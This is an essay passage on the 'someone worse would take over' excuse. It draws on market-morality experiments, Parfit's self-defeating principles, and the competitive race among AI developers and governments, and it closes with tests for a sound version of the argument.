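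In the best-known experiment on markets and morals, Falk and Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), people chose between saving a mouse's life and receiving money. When people decided alone, 46 per cent let the mouse die for €10. In a market version, a buyer and a seller could split €20 if they agreed to let the mouse die, and 72 per cent of sellers were willing to take €10 or less in at least one of 10 rounds. Prices fell sharply in a larger market. In the University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk linked the result to the thought "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will".

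Other economists disputed this interpretation. In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2014) argued that the results supported the opposite conclusion. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) noticed that people who decided alone had chosen once, while those in the market had 10 chances to give in. They ran a similar experiment in Zurich, in which taking up to 20 Swiss francs meant cancelling a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows how many people were willing to take 10 francs or less at least once.

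| | Deciding alone | In a two-person market |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 41% | 42% |
| Ten rounds | 69% | 75% |

The market made no significant difference once the number of rounds was equal. A two-person market is also a poor test of the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, because either trader can stop the harm by refusing.

Falk and colleagues tested the excuse more directly with 252 people. Some decided alone about one mouse, as before. The others decided in groups of eight, without seeing each other's choices, and if even one member took the €10, eight mice died. Significantly more people chose the money in the groups, and no group saved its mice. Group members had good reason to expect that someone else would take the money. If each person had a 46 per cent chance of taking it, the chance that at least one of the other seven would do so was about 99 per cent.

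Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir published a direct test of the replacement excuse in 2023. As Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman summarise it in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, people did not use the excuse if a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Ziegler and colleagues' own experiment shows that a norm does not always protect people. They set up markets of five buyers and five sellers, in which each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. The most profitable trades gave a buyer and seller €3.80 to share, and the least profitable gave them €0.20.

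When each trader could make only one trade, 16 per cent of participants attempted the trades that did the most harm for the least profit. When each could make up to three, 32 per cent did. In both versions, a trader who held back reduced the number of trades that could take place. In a third version, any trader could supply the whole market, so others could replace anyone who held back, and the share rose to 83 per cent. Participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets.

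Markets made up of people with similar, middling scruples ended up just as bad, so a few ruthless traders did not account for the result. Participants also traded more when the researchers had led them to expect others to be active, which suggests that the belief about replacement itself changed what they did.

Merely telling people that someone else might take their place can affect their choices. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) asked 2,414 Germans to choose between products, such as an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train ticket that caused about an eighth of the emissions. Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. In preliminary results, this made them more likely to choose the flight, and a warning that the seat might otherwise stay empty had a stronger effect. Both statements also made the selfish choice seem more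 acceptable. In contrast, views of what was appropriate had hardly differed between Ziegler and colleagues' markets.

In all these experiments, the replacement would have done the same harm, not more, so the experiments don't test George's reason. They do show that people are quick to act on the belief that they are replaceable when they profit from it, and that the belief can be true. Nearly half the people in the mouse experiment took the money when nobody could have replaced them. In a group, people like that would presumably have used being replaceable as an excuse, even though it wouldn't have affected their decision.

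### Everyone thinks they are the careful one

The claim that someone worse would take over has a further weakness, the symmetry problem, when several competitors make it about each other. If each joins a race because it believes it is the most careful, at most one is right, but all of them add to the race.

The argument that someone worse would do it resembles a failure Parfit described. He called a principle directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone follows it successfully, the aims it gives each person are achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. Suppose two parents can each spare their own child a small injury or spare the other's child a large one. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the large injury.

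Whether joining a race to build AI defeats itself in this way depends on what the competitors want. If each wants its own values to prevail, they can all pursue that aim perfectly and all end up worse off. If they all want AI to be safe whoever builds it, they share an aim, and Parfit argued that shared aims can't fail like this. The careless companies would see that they were careless and stay out. The objection to applying Parfit here is that the principle is sound and people merely misapply it, but a principle that depends on careless people recognising their own carelessness is likely to fail in practice.

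Some of the best-known AI companies began with a version of this reasoning. Before helping to found OpenAI in 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to start his own company. These companies can't all be the most careful, and each new one added a competitor.

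Suppose a careless company is going to build a powerful AI with a 60 per cent risk of disaster, while a careful company could build one with a 30 per cent risk. All competitors have an equal chance of winning, and each company that joins adds three percentage points to the risk because everyone hurries more. If only the careful company joins, the risk falls from 60 to 48 per cent. If four others also join, each wrongly believing it is the careful one, the risk rises to 70 per cent.

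The careful company was right to join even then, because the risk would have been 72 per cent without it. But the other four are just as sure that they are the careful one. With these numbers, the last of the five to join lowers the risk by two points if it is the careful one and raises it by four if it is not, so it should join only if it is more than two thirds sure that it is. If it knows only that all five companies sincerely believe they are the careful one, it should put the chance at one in five.

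### Is it a race at all?

The researcher Katja Grace questions whether AI development is a race that somebody has to run. She wrote in Time in 2023 that a country could in theory get ahead and win a classic arms race, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself. She compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but one person thinks, "I can sprint more carefully than Bob, and he might go for it."

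In the comparison to runners on ice, a careful runner can't protect the others by being first, because every runner's weight strains the same ice. The comparison will be less convincing to someone who expects the danger to come only from whoever wins. Grace says that whether going slowly is best depends on how much safety the extra time adds, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond. She also points out that the competitors have different stakes from everyone else. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, but it matters a great deal to the companies' researchers and investors.

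In an earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) objected to the assumption that economic pressure always wins. She listed valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and geoengineering. Few people anywhere have pursued human cloning, even though countries have no explicit agreement against it. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year.

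These examples are good evidence that profitable technologies don't always get built, but weaker evidence that one AI developer could stop and expect the others to follow. Regulators or widely shared taboos held back many of these technologies, so a company that abstained did not face rivals selling the same product. AI developers also earn billions from their models already, and people give up existing income less readily than possible income.

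Governments make the same argument about rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country drops safety oversight to stay ahead of a rival. The two countries are usually the United States and China. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation substantially slows innovation, and the faster country ends up more secure.

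Abiri rejects all three. On the first, the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. If it shrank by the same proportion each month, it halved about every six months, and such a short-lived lead is a small reward for permanently giving up a safeguard. On the second, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD. On the third, Abiri argues that deregulation would spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons to everyone, including the country's enemies.

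A defender of deregulation could answer that quick diffusion also makes slowing down risky, because a country that does so may lose its lead within months. Even a lead of a few months could matter a lot if AI speeds up AI research, since the leader might then pull further ahead. Car standards are also an imperfect comparison, because they applied to every car sold in a market, including imports. Abiri's case is strongest against removing safeguards that demand little of companies. Reporting serious accidents, for instance, takes a company little time, so dropping the requirement would do little to preserve a lead.

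### The answer that some really are more careful

People who defend staying in the race reply that competitors may all say the same things about themselves, but outside evaluators can still find differences between them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, published independent experts' grades for seven AI developers' safety practices. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI got a C, and two Chinese companies failed. The grades give some support to the claim that developers differ, but they also show that the most careful company in an industry can fall well short of what experts want.

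Defenders can add that, to do good, a company only has to be more careful than whoever would otherwise have had its place, and several companies can meet that standard at once. This is a strong reply when a company displaces one particular rival, as George would. But a new competitor usually takes customers, staff and chances of winning from everyone, including rivals more careful than itself. Suppose three equally strong companies would build AI with risks of 20, 40 and 60 per cent. A fourth with a risk of 45 per cent is safer than the worst of them, but with an equal chance of winning it raises the average risk from 40 to about 41 per cent, before counting any risk from extra hurry. To reduce the risk, a new company has to be safer than the average of those it displaces, and not every company can be safer than average.

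### What staying in does to people

Even an actor that starts out more careful may not stay that way, because money can change people's judgement without their noticing. In an experiment that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published in 1995, pairs of people read the evidence from a lawsuit over a road accident and tried to negotiate a settlement. When they learned which side they represented before reading, 28 per cent of pairs failed to agree. When they learned it afterwards, only 6 per cent failed. Both groups had the same evidence and financial incentives, but those who knew their side beforehand apparently read the evidence in its favour. Someone who owns shares in an AI company is in a similar position when judging how dangerous its rivals are.

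Staying at the frontier also takes a lot of money, and raising it can require further compromises. OpenAI began as a non-profit, but it needed billions of dollars for computing, so in 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. It removed the cap in 2025. That July, Wired reported that Dario Amodei had told Anthropic's staff in a message that the company would seek investment from Gulf states, even though this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

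Amodei may have been right that Anthropic needed the money to stay at the frontier. But an actor that treats its place in the race as the means to all its other goals can justify each new compromise the same way, and the argument sets no limit on these compromises.

The evidence on habit is mixed. In the Zurich experiment, people did not become steadily more selfish over the 10 rounds, and about 40 per cent of those deciding alone for 10 rounds named the same price every time. Most of the others sold cheaply at least once. An actor that stays in a dangerous business will face many such decisions, and one lapse may be enough to cause irreversible harm. Falk and colleagues also ran a version of their group experiment with donations to a children's cancer charity. When people repeated it, those in groups chose the money more often than they had the first time, but those deciding alone did not.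 When group members chose in turn, almost nobody picked the charity after learning that someone had already taken the money.

People who stay in order to object may end up keeping quiet out of loyalty. James Thomson, who worked on Asian policy in the American government during the Vietnam War, described an "effectiveness trap" in a 1968 article. Officials who had doubts kept quiet about the current decision so that they would be heard on a more important one later. They could do this indefinitely, because a more important decision always seemed to lie ahead. Thomson was describing colleagues from memory, so his account can't show how common the trap was. But people who stay for the sake of influence tend to overlook the risk he identified, which is that they may never use their influence because they are trying to protect it.

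None of this makes change inevitable. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026 after years of competing at the frontier, although the contract was small relative to its revenue. An actor that plans to stay should still assume that its judgement will become less reliable, and decide now what would make it leave.

### What a sound case needs

Someone who says a worse rival would take over can support the claim by naming the rival, estimating the replacement rate, and saying how they will use their remaining influence. They can also set a condition for leaving and let outsiders check all of this. The table applies these tests to George, to British arms sales to Saudi Arabia, and to Anthropic's decision to stay at the frontier.

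| Test | George | British arms sales | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the rival? | A particular chemist | "Other Western countries" | Authoritarian states and less careful developers |
| What is the replacement rate? | One, by assumption | "Rapidly" filled, with no estimate | No published estimate |
| What is the influence for? | Slowing the research | Applying stricter conditions to sales | Safety research, setting an example, pressing for regulation |
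| What would make it leave? | Nothing stated | A clear risk that buyers would use the weapons in serious violations of the laws of war | Coming to believe that nobody can build AI safely |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Parliament and the courts | Outside evaluators, though the company writes its own risk reports |

The British case shows why the argument is suspect when it doesn't specify the rival. The most likely Western alternatives to Britain included France and Germany, which had signed the same international treaty on arms sales. Suppliers were not always replaced quickly, either. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Germany stopped most arms exports to Saudi Arabia. Germany makes parts of the Typhoon fighter, so its decision also held up a planned British sale of 48 Typhoons until January 2024. France was an obvious alternative supplier, but Saudi Arabia had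 not bought French fighters by then. Germany had unusual power because it could block exports of a jointly built aircraft, whereas a supplier of rifle ammunition would be much easier to replace.

The courts tested whether Britain was using its influence as it claimed. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully in licensing the sales, because they had not assessed whether earlier Saudi air strikes had broken the laws of war. The government made that assessment and resumed licensing a year later. Without an outside check, it could have kept citing its high standards without making the assessment they depended on.

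A condition for leaving works best if the actor sets it in advance and outsiders can observe whether it has been met. "We will leave if we lose our influence" is hard to apply, because people who stay can nearly always point to some influence they still have. A researcher could instead decide to resign if her company releases a model after its own safety team has formally objected, or if it ignores three of her written warnings in a year. She could give these conditions to a friend who has no financial or social ties to the company.
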